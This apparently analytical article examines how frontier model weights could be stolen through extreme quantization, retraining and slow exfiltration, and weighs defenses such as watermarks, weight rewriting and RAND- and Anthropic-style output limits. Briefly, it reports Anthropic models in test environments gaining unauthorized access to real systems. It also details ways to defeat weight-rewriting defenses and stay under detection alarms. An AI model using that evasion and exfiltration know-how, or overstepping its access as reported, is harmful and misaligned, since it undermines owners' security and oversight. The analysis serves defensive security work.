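The retraining adds very little knowledge by itself. When the researchers gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6 percent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25. Any knowledge the retrained copies show beyond that must have been preserved in the compressed file.

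### Results by bits per weight

Brown and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2 models. Their results table labels the copies "low", "medium" and "high" compression, but these labels appear to be reversed. The "high compression" copies score best, and the paper's text gives the lowest 7B score to the copy with the fewest bits. The MMLU scores below are therefore arranged by bits per weight.

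| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Retrained copy | AQLM copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

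At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model performed no better than chance when compressed with AQLM, while the retrained copy lost only 1.6 points. A trillion weights compressed this much would take up about 144 GB and take 32 hours to send over a 10-megabit connection, compared with 4.8 days for an ordinary 4-bit copy.

MMLU overstates the quality of this copy, though. The researchers also measured how well each model predicts web text, and their figures convert to a perplexity of about 27 for the original, 28 for the 2.03-bit copy and 40 for the 1.15-bit copy. The 1.15-bit copy was therefore much worse than the original at predicting ordinary text, even though it answered nearly as many of MMLU's four-option questions correctly.

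The larger model did worse. It lost five points at 3 bits, no better than AQLM, and 22 points at 1.52 bits. With Chen and colleagues' HPTQ, Qwen3-8B had lost only two points at 3.125 bits, without retraining.

The likely reason is the training budget. The 1.5B model was retrained on a billion tokens, or two for every three weights. The 7B model was retrained on 50 million, or one for every 140 weights. With a larger budget, it might have recovered as well as the small one, but the experiment doesn't settle this. The paper also doesn't report giving the AQLM copies the same retraining, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage on the small model comes from the compression method rather than the extra training.

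### The 16-fold claim

The 1.15-bit copy is about 13.9 times smaller than the 16-bit original, though Brown and colleagues describe it as 16 times smaller, with no loss of performance on tasks. A copy 16 times smaller would have one bit per weight, and they didn't test one. It would score about 53, judging by a straight line between the scores at 0.58 and 1.15 bits. That is a loss of three points, compared with 1.6 for the 1.15-bit copy.

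They also write that models are 10 to 100 times more compressible than standard practice suggests. But standard practice already includes 4-bit copies, and the 1.15-bit copy is only about 3.5 times smaller than those.

For large models, the gain over existing methods may be smaller still. Unsloth's 1.7-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1 kept most of the original's ability on short reasoning tasks without retraining. Going from 1.7 bits to 1.15 would cut the file by another third, which would save a thief some time but require a training project that the R1 copy didn't need.

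### The 100-fold claim

A copy 100 times smaller would have 0.16 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues did not measure task scores for any copy near that size. They base the 100-fold claim mainly on Meta's Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per weight. They did not run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models because of the cost, and they say only that such compression "may be possible".

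The experiment measured closeness as the average squared difference between original and restored weights. This is a weak guide to whether a model works, since GPTQ often improves a copy by moving weights farther from their original values. The measure also depends on how large the weights are. If one model's weights are half the size of another's, the same proportional damage gives a quarter of the squared error. A very low error in a large model could therefore mean either that the copy is accurate or that the weights are small.

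Theory gives a reason for doubt. If weights were independent and followed a bell curve, the smallest possible squared error at *b* bits per weight, relative to the squared weights, would be 4^(−*b*):

| Bits per weight | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 87% |

Real weights contain patterns that a good compression method can exploit, so the true limit is lower. But a nearly exact copy at 0.1 bits would be possible only if the weights were extremely regular.

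The knowledge stored in a model also limits how far it can be compressed. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated from controlled experiments that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold 140 billion bits of knowledge. A copy compressed to 0.1 bits per weight would be only 7 billion bits in size. If the original were full, the copy would be missing at least 95 percent of its knowledge, and retraining could restore only what was in the new training text. Nobody knows how full frontier models are, so this limit rules out a nearly complete copy but not a useful one.

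The evidence from the smaller models is also unclear. Brown and colleagues write that performance in the Pythia family, a set of small research models, starts to fall sharply at around 0.1 bits. But in their chart caption, they put that point at 0.5 to 0.6 bits for the smallest model and describe the trend for the others as less clear.

### Other methods below one bit

Several groups have built and tested copies this small for phones and other cheap devices. *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced each large table of weights with two narrow tables containing only plus and minus ones, along with some 16-bit scales. Narrower tables use fewer bits per original weight. *LittleBit-2* (Lee and Kim) improved the starting point for training these tables. *NANOQUANT* (Chong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar structure but fitted it to a finished model with little calibration text,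 and *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refined that fit.

The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2. (The original scores for Gemma and Qwen3 come from Chong and colleagues.)

| Model | Method | Original | 1 bit | 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | LittleBit | 4.88 | 8.18 | 15.09 |
| Llama-3 8B | LittleBit-2 | 6.10 | 11.53 | 23.74 |
| QwQ-32B | LittleBit | 6.34 | 12.08 | 35.26 |
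| Gemma-3 27B | LittleBit-2 | 4.88 | | 16.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | ShamAN-Q | 7.89 | 13.80 | |

At 0.1 bits, the copies still produced language, but their perplexity was three to six times that of the originals. The Gemma-3 27B copy averaged 47 percent on five multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 35 percent. Lee and colleagues describe a "quantization cliff" between 0.3 and 0.1 bits.

A thief could retrain such a copy too, but nobody has measured how much that would recover. The LittleBit copies have less room to improve than they appear to, because making them already involves long training with the original model as a teacher. A thief who took only the compressed copy couldn't repeat that training.

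File size also shrinks by less than the number of bits per weight suggests. At 0.1 bits per weight, LittleBit would make Llama-2 70B about 70 times smaller, not 160 times, because the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back remain in 16 bits.

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to compress. The ShamAN-Q tests at one bit show a slight trend in that direction, with perplexity rising by 81 percent for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, 78 percent for one with 1.7 billion and 75 percent for one with 4 billion. But QwQ-32B, a reasoning model and the largest in the LittleBit tests, degraded more at 0.1 bits than much smaller models did.

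### Repairing a frontier model

A billion tokens is about 0.014 percent of the 7 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million. If repairing a model like Grok 4 took the same share of its original training cost, the repair would cost about $70,000. Even at a hundred times that amount, it would cost far less than developing the model.

The main difficulty may be getting the right training data, rather than money. Qwen2-1.5B is a small chat model, and public text and public examples of good answers cover most of what it can do. Frontier models get much of their skill in reasoning, programming and working as agents from later training on tasks that developers keep secret, which a thief wouldn't have. If compression to one bit damaged those skills, ordinary web text might not restore them, and MMLU scores wouldn't show the damage. Brown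 and colleagues didn't test a reasoning model or any model close to frontier size.

Retraining also needs more hardware than running the model. Ordinary fine-tuning of a trillion-weight model takes about 150 chips, which a government could easily supply but a small criminal group would have more trouble getting.

### How long the theft would take

To show why size matters, Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for the number of days a theft takes:

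*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the size of the original in bits. *c* is the size of the compressed copy divided by the size of the original, so a copy four times smaller has a *c* of 1/4. The paper calls this the compression ratio, though most people use that term for the inverse. *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of the bits sent to those accounts that could carry stolen data.

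Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights in 16 bits, roughly what they assume for GPT-4, so *M* is 28.8 trillion bits. They assume 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users, and a share of one-tenth. A user who receives ten pages of text a day accounts for 240,000 bits. The thief could then move

240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits per day,

which is 600 megabytes. The uncompressed model would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years.

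If the owner has a constant chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the thief goes undetected for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1 percent. The last column of the table below uses 1 percent instead. The row for 1.15 bits applies their formula to the smallest copy that kept nearly all its MMLU score.

| Bits per weight | *c* | Days, text only | Success at 0.1% per day | Success at 1% per day |
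|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1,500 | 22% | almost 0 |
| 1.15 | 1/13.9 | 431 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1/32 | 187.5 | 83% | 15% |

The last row is the paper's own compressed case. It uses fewer bits per weight than any copy tested on MMLU, and even at 0.58 bits the small model had lost a quarter of its accuracy above chance. The 1.15-bit row is easier to defend, although it too assumes that a model a thousand times larger would compress as well as the small one.

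The kind of service matters even more than compression. These are the times when the average user also receives one image a day, then half an hour of audio, then half an hour of video:

| What users receive | 16 bits | 4 bits | 0.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 1,500 days | 187.5 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 29 days | 3.7 days |
| With audio | 5.9 days | 1.5 days | 4.5 hours |
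| With video | 3.7 hours | 56 minutes | 7 minutes |

The reduction "from months to days" in the paper's summary applies to the service with images. For text alone, the time falls from 16 years to six months. One image a day adds 50 times as much data as ten pages of text, so Brown and colleagues suggest that owners separate the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and sound. The language model's servers would then need to send out little more than text.

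Ten pages a day is probably too low an estimate for many customers now. A programmer who runs coding agents may receive that much in minutes, and higher output per customer would shorten the theft proportionally. The assumption of 200,000 accounts, however, strongly favors the thief. With 2,000 accounts, the 0.5-bit copy would take 51 years to steal through a text service and about a year through one with images.

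### A constant chance of detection

At a daily detection rate of 0.1 percent, the owner would take an average of 1,000 days to notice an intruder who was continuously sending out data. Brown and colleagues call the figure highly situational and assume that a careful thief would keep it low. The thief's chances depend heavily on this rate. At 1 percent, compression to half a bit raises them on a text service from almost nothing to only 15 percent.

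Their model also keeps the daily risk of detection fixed however much data the thief sends, and they list this as a limitation. If the risk instead rose in proportion to the traffic, sending the data half as fast would take twice as long at half the daily risk, so the thief would gain nothing by being patient. Compression would still help, because less data would have to pass the monitors.

The formula also assumes that the chance of discovery each day is independent of the days before. In practice, a monitor that can't detect the theft on the first day will probably miss it on the hundredth. If half of all owners had such a blind spot and the rest had a 1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needed 1,500 days would succeed half the time, and one who needed 187.5 days would succeed 58 percent of the time. Compression would then make much less difference, and the owner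 would gain more from finding the blind spot.

The model leaves out the risk that the owner might detect the compression, since clustering billions of weights takes computing time on the owner's machines. Under the original assumptions, monitoring would have to catch about 73 percent of such jobs to make a half-bit copy no better for the thief than a 4-bit one. That would be hard, but an owner who knows exactly which programs should be running on a server has a reasonable chance of noticing a new one. Chong and colleagues needed 13 hours on one H100 to compress Llama-2 70B from 138 GB to 5.35 GB, so such jobs are neither instant nor especially large.

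### Training a model to resist compression

Brown and colleagues tested three ways to protect the weights themselves. One is to make them harder to compress. When two rows in a table of weights tend to rise and fall together, a codebook can describe both more cheaply. The researchers therefore trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for another 100 million tokens with a penalty on such correlations:

penalty = sum of the squared covariances between different rows

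Covariance measures how much two rows vary together, and it is zero for unrelated rows. The goal of training is to keep the penalty low without making the model worse at predicting text.

This made the weights 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, most consistently at the lowest numbers of bits. In the timing model, a file 10 percent larger would take 206 days instead of 187.5 and lower the thief's chance of success from 83 to 81 percent. The researchers measured only weight error, so it is unclear whether any of the effect would remain after the thief retrained the copy. Halving the outgoing bandwidth would help the owner far more.

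### Changing the form of the weights

Buck Shlegeris proposed another defense in 2023, which is to keep rewriting the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. A thief who needs months to copy the weights would then collect pieces from different versions that don't fit together.

This is possible because some parts of a model matter only in combination. Suppose a result depends on the product of two weights, which are 2 and 3 on Monday. On Tuesday the owner multiplies the first by 5 and divides the second by 5, giving 10 and 0.6. The product is still 6. A thief who took the first weight on Monday and the second on Tuesday would have 2 and 0.6, whose product is 1.2. Brown and colleagues studied the same method on whole tables of weights in the attention layers, where a rotation replaces the multiplication by 5.

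However, the product never changes. Anyone who can read both weights on the same day can work out that it is 6 and rewrite the pair in a standard form, such as two equal numbers of about 2.45, which will be the same on Monday and Tuesday. For tables of weights, a calculation called the singular value decomposition produces such a form, so a thief could convert each piece to it before sending the piece out.

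With tables, the conversion leaves some ambiguity, which the thief has to remove by training. To test this, the researchers put a converted layer from Qwen2.5-1.5B into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained only the rotations that connected it. The layer became useful again within tens of steps. Relearning every layer at once was much harder, and they did not carry out the full layer-by-layer attack. The defense would therefore take a thief some effort to overcome, but they conclude that it isn't sufficient alone.

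Adding noise to the weights raised the conversion's error by almost 50 percent, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent. Brown and colleagues expect that a sophisticated thief could filter out such simple noise. The approach also works only if the thief cannot save one complete version anywhere on the owner's systems, which is easier to do with a compressed version because it takes up much less space.

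### Watermarks in the weights

The defense that Brown and colleagues favor marks the weights so that an owner who later finds a copy can tell when and where it was taken. It does not prevent theft. The watermark encodes a 128-bit message, such as the time and the server's location, with extra bits for correcting errors, as tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. To read a bit, the owner multiplies those weights by a stored pattern of plus and minus ones and sums the results. The original weights mostly cancel out, while the tiny changes accumulate.

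Writing the mark takes a tenth of a second on one A100 chip, so an owner could give every server its own and renew it often. The researchers also chose the changes so that ordinary further training would tend not to disturb them. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole message. (The code they name can guarantee to repair only about 1.4 percent, so an error rate close to 3 percent might have defeated it.)

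That test was much gentler than the theft they describe, in which the thief retrains the model on a billion tokens, over 800 times more than the test used. They report no test of the watermark on a compressed copy, and they say they did not deliberately try to remove the watermark.

Other researchers have tested watermarks on quantized models, and most of the marks survived:

- *LineageMark* (2026) put four watermarks into OPT-1.3B. All four were perfectly readable after 8-bit quantization, and more than 90 percent readable after 4-bit.
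- *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) hides a mark in the way the router picks experts. Rounding the router to 8 or 4 bits left at least 96.9 percent of checks successful with three different methods, including GPTQ.
- *OpenStamp* (2026) builds a watermark into the weights that shows up in the text the model writes. Quantization hardly affected it or the rival methods in the paper.

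These results make sense for marks spread over many weights, because rounding errors are largely random and tend to cancel in the sum used to detect the mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), however, argues that earlier schemes withstand quantization and fine-tuning poorly, though it also proposes a rival scheme. None of the results above comes from a copy at about one bit per weight, which loses far more detail than a 4-bit copy.

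Retraining looks like the greater danger to watermarks. In the *OpenStamp* tests, every watermark weakened as Llama-2-7B trained on about 60 million tokens of web text, a seventeenth of what the thief in Brown and colleagues' experiment would use. *EditMark* (2025) reports a mark that stayed largely intact after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning made only one pass through the data.

An owner can make a watermark somewhat more durable by strengthening it, perhaps with a small loss in quality. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) describes a watermark that enters a model through its training data. When marked examples made up 3.3 percent of the data, long enough fine-tuning made the watermark undetectable in some models. At 6.6 percent, it remained detectable in every test.

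Even a durable watermark is useful only if the owner can examine the stolen model. The owner needs the weights to read Brown and colleagues' watermark. If someone posts the weights online, as miqudev did with Mistral's model, the owner can use the watermark to trace the leak. But if a government runs a stolen model on its own machines, the owner can't read the watermark and may never learn that the copy exists.

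## Output limits proposed by RAND and used by Anthropic

To steal the weights of a large model, a thief has to get something like a terabyte out of a company's network, about 50 billion times as much data as a 20-character password. The owner can make this harder by restricting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Even an intruder who read every weight and quantized the model might then need years to send the copy out.

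In Brown and colleagues' timing model, the thief's bandwidth depended on the service's ordinary traffic. An output limit lets the owner choose it instead.

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers each would probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the levels as stopping amateurs at level 1, opportunistic professionals at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, most standard operations by leading state-grade hackers at level 4, and most top-priority operations by the same hackers at level 5.

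### Any code, but little output

RAND's level 3 would bar even authorized staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Staff would work through a restricted interface, and one option for that interface is an output limit. Researchers could run any code on the machine that holds the weights, but the total output would have to stay below a ceiling, such as 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.

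An output limit is attractive because nobody has to judge whether the code is safe, which is hard to do. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight, which looks harmless but could be run again for every weight in the model. With an output limit, the program could run any number of times and the results would still leave slowly. A GPTQ job could also run behind the limit, as long as the quantized copy stayed there.

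RAND gives the example of a server with two connections, one that only takes in code and data and another that returns results at no more than 400 KB an hour. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month and setting a hard limit, such as 50, on the number of accounts.

These allowances are more than enough for someone who only wants to read the results. RAND assumes that a researcher can read at most about 100 bits per second, while 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits per second. Reading at full speed for 160 hours a month would cover about 7 MB, so a 1 GB quota is about 140 times what a person could read. However, charts and logs take more space than text, and RAND notes that researchers may need new tools to communicate using less data.

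Level 4 adds a second limit, which hardware must enforce. RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth, because an intruder who controls all the software on a server can switch off a software limit but can't make the cable faster. RAND suggests a ceiling of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year but says more research is needed to set it accurately. This limit is looser than the 1 percent at level 3, but it covers every connection out of the protected machines, including those that serve customers.

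For a 1 TB model, a limit of 5 percent a year averages about 12,700 bits per second. An old serial connection running at 9,600 bits per second would stay within that limit.

### The numbers for a one-terabyte model

A 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per weight has 500 billion weights. A 4-bit copy takes up 250 GB, not counting the scales. The last column of the table uses 100 GB, a tenth of the stored size, which is the largest figure RAND thinks an owner should plan for.

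| Limit | Output per year | Time for 1 TB | Time for 250 GB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |
| 1% of stored size a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| One account, 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 21 years | 8 years |
| 5% of stored size a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |

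The hourly limit is well within the 1 percent ceiling, but the monthly quotas are not. A single full quota already exceeds 1 percent of a 1 TB model per year, and fifty of them come to 60 percent. The model would have to be 60 TB in size for fifty quotas to add up to 1 percent. (Elsewhere in its level 3 advice, RAND allows up to 100 people this kind of access. With a quota each, they could take out the entire 16-bit file in ten months.)

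The quotas still work against a lone employee, who would need eight years to take even the 100 GB copy. They are much less effective against an intruder who has broken into the system that issues accounts or collected many employees' credentials. An intruder with ten accounts would need ten months to take the same copy.

Quotas that reset each month also allow bursts around the reset date. Fifty users could use up their allowances on the last day of one month and again on the first day of the next, extracting 100 GB in two days. A limit on the continuous rate, such as a slow cable, doesn't allow such bursts.

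### Effective size

The effective size of a model is the smallest amount of data a thief would need to steal to gain a capability worth protecting. RAND advises owners to base their output limits on this size and to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, even if the owner stores 16. It also warns that part of a mixture-of-experts model, such as 25 percent of the weights, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Because people will probably find other ways to reduce the data needed, RAND recommends assuming an effective size of at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably less.

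The two examples alone reduce the size by more than a factor of ten. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 divides the size by four, and taking a quarter of the weights divides it by four again. A thief who could do both would need to steal only a sixteenth as much data, or 62.5 GB for the 1 TB model.

It is unclear whether a quarter of the weights would be very useful. A thief would have to work out which experts to take, as the pruning method REAP does, and even then a frontier model might not work well without the other three-quarters. The stolen part might still be good enough for one narrow skill, such as finding software flaws.

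Owners can no longer treat the tenfold allowance for compression as a safety margin. For a model stored at 16 bits, a tenth of the size means 1.6 bits per weight. In mid-2024, that was well below the 4-bit copies in common use. But by January 2025, Unsloth's smallest copy of DeepSeek-R1 was nearly that small and still did well on short reasoning tests.

RAND doubts that a very small part of the weights, such as 1 percent, is useful, though it says this may change. It also notes that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A model with 30 billion weights takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits. To make stealing it take ten years, the owner would have to limit total output to 1.5 GB a year, or about 380 bits per second across all users.

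### Setting the limit from the effective size

A percentage of the stored size is easy to remember but ties the limit to the wrong quantity. The owner can start from the copy a thief would take:

*E* = *N* × *b* × *f* / 8

*C* = *E* / *T*

*N* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bits per weight in the smallest useful copy, and *f* is the share of the weights that a thief needs. *E* is then the effective size in bytes. *T* is the shortest time, in years, that the owner will accept for a theft, and *C* is the most data that may leave per year.

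If *E* is a tenth of the stored size, RAND's ceiling of 1 percent a year corresponds to a *T* of ten years and its ceiling of 5 percent to a *T* of two. Other assumptions about the smallest useful copy give these limits for a model with 500 billion weights:

| Smallest useful copy | Effective size | Limit for a 2-year theft | Limit for a 10-year theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, all weights | 250 GB | 125 GB a year | 25 GB a year |
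| 2 bits, all weights | 125 GB | 63 GB a year | 13 GB a year |
| 1.6 bits, all weights | 100 GB | 50 GB a year | 10 GB a year |
| 1.15 bits, all weights, retrained afterward | 72 GB | 36 GB a year | 7 GB a year |
| 4 bits, a quarter of the weights | 62.5 GB | 31 GB a year | 6 GB a year |

The row for 1.15 bits relies on Brown and colleagues' result for a very small model. Even so, the limits in the table differ by only a factor of four for the same *T*. Uncertainty about compression matters, but having no output limit is a much bigger problem than guessing 2 bits instead of 1.15.

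The choice of *T* depends on how long the model stays worth stealing. Rinberg and colleagues note that a copy that takes months or years to arrive may have lost its value by then. Two years is a long time by that standard, since a thief who had begun two years before the release of Kimi K3 would have ended up with a worse model than Kimi K3, which is free.

*T* also gives the owner time to notice a theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, until someone outside the company reported it. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of the report, and nobody took any weights. If the intruders had reached the weights of a 1 TB model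 behind a limit of 50 GB a year, they could have copied less than 4 GB in four weeks.

A limit set as a percentage of stored size also gives odd results for models that already use 4-bit weights, because it depends on the format in which the owner stores the model. For Kimi K3, 5 percent of the 16-bit size of 5.6 TB is 280 GB a year, but 5 percent of the released 1.56 TB file is only 78 GB a year. A 1.6-bit copy would take up 560 GB in either case, so stealing it would take two years under the first limit and more than seven under the second. The formula would give the same limit for both formats because it counts weights instead of stored bytes.

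The limit also has to cover the combined output of every system that holds the weights. RAND allows an owner to have several protected setups, ranging from a single device to a whole data center, and adds up the connections of all of them. If 200 servers each had a limit of 50 GB a year, an intruder who controlled them all could send out 10 TB a year, or 100 GB in less than four days. If the servers shared one 50 GB limit, each could send an average of only 250 MB a year, or about 63 bits per second. Rinberg and colleagues describe a similar attack in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can respond.

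Research is possible under a strict limit on total output. An allowance of 10 GB a year, split among 50 researchers, gives each about 17 MB a month. That is a sixtieth of the quota RAND suggests but more than twice what a person could read in that time.

### The experts' disagreement

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, including 14 from frontier AI companies, and describes a "heated debate" about output limits. Some of the experts thought the limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly restrict legitimate work. Others said the limits would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

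The effect of an output limit depends on which machines it is meant for. On a research server, it would probably interfere little with most work, since people can't read fast enough to need much output. It would interfere more with work that has to move large results elsewhere, such as recordings of a model's internal activity for interpretability research. RAND notes that popular software for this research and for debugging gives users full access to the weights, so it would have to be rebuilt to work with any of the report's restricted interfaces.

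The level 4 ceiling would be too low for a service with many customers. For a 1 TB model, it allows an average of 12,700 bits per second. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so this is about 400 tokens per second, enough for ten customers receiving 40 tokens per second each. Rinberg and colleagues report that companies serving models often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes per day. If 100 GB of that is output, the total is 36.5 TB a year, or 730 times the ceiling.

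The owner could exempt answers to customers and apply the strict limit to all other traffic, but weights could still leak through the answers. Rinberg and colleagues and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) show that checking the served text can reduce this leak but can't eliminate it, because a server has to send answers.

RAND also recommends limiting how fast each customer account can receive answers. It estimates that stealing all the weights would probably take months even at 100 tokens per second. That estimate is very cautious for one account. If a model has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so stealing 100 GB would take 15 years. With 50 accounts it would take less than four months, so the limit is useful only if the model's owner can also detect when one person controls many accounts.

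An output limit covers only the routes it is built into, so it does not stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building. RAND therefore combines it with physical measures, such as regular searches for unauthorized devices at level 3 and removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy at level 4.

Output limits can also have exceptions for legitimate transfers. When a company opens a new data center, it has to send the complete model there, which any useful limit would block. RAND proposes that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy and fix the number of copies in advance. A thief who could get a false request approved, or add a destination to a real one, would avoid the bandwidth limit. These approvals become more routine as a company sends out new quantized versions for its customers more often.

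The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the company cuts that number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease the conflict. Fifty researchers who can run code behind a strict output limit are a much smaller risk than fifty who can copy the file.

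### Anthropic's controls since May 2025

Anthropic introduced output limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had defined for more dangerous models. (The number does not refer to RAND's level 3.) Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the limits, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, among more than 100 new security controls. It describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the other controls, most of which followed established practice at other companies.

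The controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that contain the weights. Anthropic said in its announcement that this makes the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. If unusually heavy traffic suggests that someone is taking the weights, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed.

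This describes an alarm as well as a ceiling on outgoing traffic, and quantization affects them differently. The ceiling delays a thief in proportion to the size of the copy. The alarm depends on how far the theft stands out from normal traffic, and a 4-bit copy stands out less because a thief can send it at a quarter of the speed needed to send the 16-bit original in the same time. If the thief knows how much traffic sets off the alarm, that amount becomes the real limit, and the owner should choose it with the same formula.

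To set up the controls, Anthropic first had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. It found that this knowledge also helped it detect and respond to other problems. It considered the controls a step toward keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually become necessary.

Under a second control from May 2025, any employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. An engineer who wanted to quantize a model would presumably need this permission, so a colleague would at least know about the job. The approval would not prevent the engineer from keeping an extra copy, but the output limit is meant to make it harder to move that copy out of the company's systems.

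Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, describes the next round of changes. In April the company paused much of its other work to strengthen its defenses, because it had concluded that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Among other things, it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights.

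With blocking by default, an intruder on such a cluster could no longer send a file to an arbitrary server on the internet and would have to use a connection that Anthropic had approved for some other purpose. That connection may be fast, so the owner still needs a bandwidth limit to restrict how much data can leave.

Anthropic now has another reason for both, because it lists its own models breaking out of its systems as a risk alongside the theft of weights. In the incidents it reported that summer, models in outside testing environments gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. None involved stolen weights. The models had internet access because of a configuration error in one set of cases and by design in another.

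Neither the 2025 report nor the August 2026 post gives a number for the bandwidth limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take or tell whether Anthropic assumes a 16-bit file, a 4-bit copy or something smaller. The company may prefer to keep the alarm threshold secret, since a thief who knew it could stay just below it. It could still publish the effective size it assumes, as a share of the original, and the minimum time it wants a theft to take.

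### A dispute about insiders

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "basic insiders", meaning people without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded state hackers who target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders", who have such access or can request it. An engineer who quantizes models needs that access, so the standard did not cover the person best placed to make a compact copy. RAND's level 3, by contrast, covers insiders in general.

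On the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy in another way. Anthropic had promised in the policy to protect against corporate espionage teams, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centers. With an executive's support, a team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights without much trouble. Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of this, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

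Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the policy excluded this threat because people at a cloud provider who have authorized access to the weights count as sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft. Habryka answered that almost nobody at the providers has authorized access but many people can reach the machines. Karnofsky said he did not know why the policy's definition referred to access to systems instead of weights and that he would push for a clearer version.

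Another commenter defended the providers, writing that Amazon's servers give employees no way to read customers' data and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka responded that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

The policy was badly worded, but nobody in the exchange showed that a provider's staff could extract the weights. The exchange did point to a gap in output limits, which restrict network traffic and so can't stop someone who controls the building and can attach equipment directly to a server.

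Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It separates this promise from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone.

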